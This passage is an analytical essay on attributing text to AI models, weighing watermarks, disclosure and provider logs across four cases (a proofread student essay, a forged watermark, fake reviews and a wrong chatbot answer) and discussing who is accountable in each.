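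Readers learn much more from an honest written disclosure than from a watermark. But a person who uses AI to fabricate evidence has no reason to describe the process accurately, so investigators may still need a watermark or a log. Germani and Spitale accept that disclosure cannot scale to billions of items, and they support watermarks for identifying fully automated content, such as posts by bots.

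The claim that watermarks tend to be all-or-nothing is too strong for text, because a detector's score falls gradually with editing. Reporting the score instead of a yes-or-no verdict would preserve some information about how much of the wording came from the model, but it would not show where the ideas came from.

### Four disputed texts

A student writes a 2,000-token essay and asks a model to correct the grammar. The model changes 40 tokens. If the university asks the model whether it wrote the essay, "yes" would be wrong about nearly all the wording, and "no" would leave out the corrections. A watermark would probably be too weak to detect. Suppose each correction had an 88% chance of matching a green-list key, as in the earlier example with two equally likely words, while the student's words matched half the time. The essay would have about 15 extra green tokens and a *z* of 0.7, which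 about a quarter of unmarked essays would reach.

The student can give the university the original draft and the conversation with the model, which are better evidence than either method provides because they would show what the model changed. That matters if the rules allow proofreading but forbid AI drafting. If the rules forbid all AI help, even 40 corrections would break them. In either case, the student is accountable to the university for the essay and for following its rules. The provider is accountable for its detector's error rate if the university relies on the detector to accuse someone.

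Someone could falsely accuse a neighbour of fraud and forge an AI company's watermark on the accusation, perhaps by inserting it into a genuine watermarked text. The company's model might classify the result as its own if the style is familiar, or as someone else's, and the neighbour would have little reason to trust either answer. A journalist or anyone else with access to the watermark detector could find a match, but it would attribute the accusation to the wrong source.

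If the company had kept a log, it could show a court the original text, which lacked the accusation, as strong evidence that somebody added it later. Finding nothing in the log would be weaker evidence, because the company has an interest in the outcome and outsiders may not know whether the log is complete. Earp reports a related concern from Räz, who thinks disinterested parties, not AI companies, should settle disputes about authorship.

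Neither the model's answer nor the watermark can show that the accusation is false, so the neighbour would need other evidence, such as bank records. The person who wrote and published the accusation should answer to the neighbour for it, and would have to even if an AI had written every word. The company might have to explain why its watermark was easy to forge, but it did not make the accusation.

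A restaurant owner runs an open-weight model at home and uses it to write 20 bad reviews of a rival under invented names. The reviews have no watermark, but that doesn't show whether AI wrote them. The rival could download a likely model and ask whether it wrote the reviews, and the owner could repeat the test. But the rival would first have to guess the right model, and even then its answer would be unreliable.

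A regulator or court could use the review site's account records to find out who posted the reviews, without identifying the model. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the US Federal Trade Commission's rule against fake reviews covers AI-generated reviews attributed to people who do not exist. Penalties can reach roughly $50,000 per violation. The restaurant owner would therefore be accountable for the reviews whichever model wrote them. If the rival also sued the model's developer in California, the developer could not argue that the model had caused the harm autonomously, but it could argue that the owner had caused it by choosing to post fake reviews.

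A shop runs its customer chat on models from two suppliers. A customer asks how long she has to return a coat, and the chat replies, "You have 30 days to return it." The real limit is 14 days. If each model had a 90% chance of writing that exact sentence, reading it would not make either one more likely to be the source. Each model could reasonably classify the sentence as probably its own. A watermark would not help either, because the sentence is too short to carry a detectable one.

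The shop's record of the chat could show which supplier's model answered, but the customer doesn't need to know. She dealt with the shop, so the shop should be accountable to her for the mistake. The record matters if the shop wants that supplier to fix the model or share the cost.
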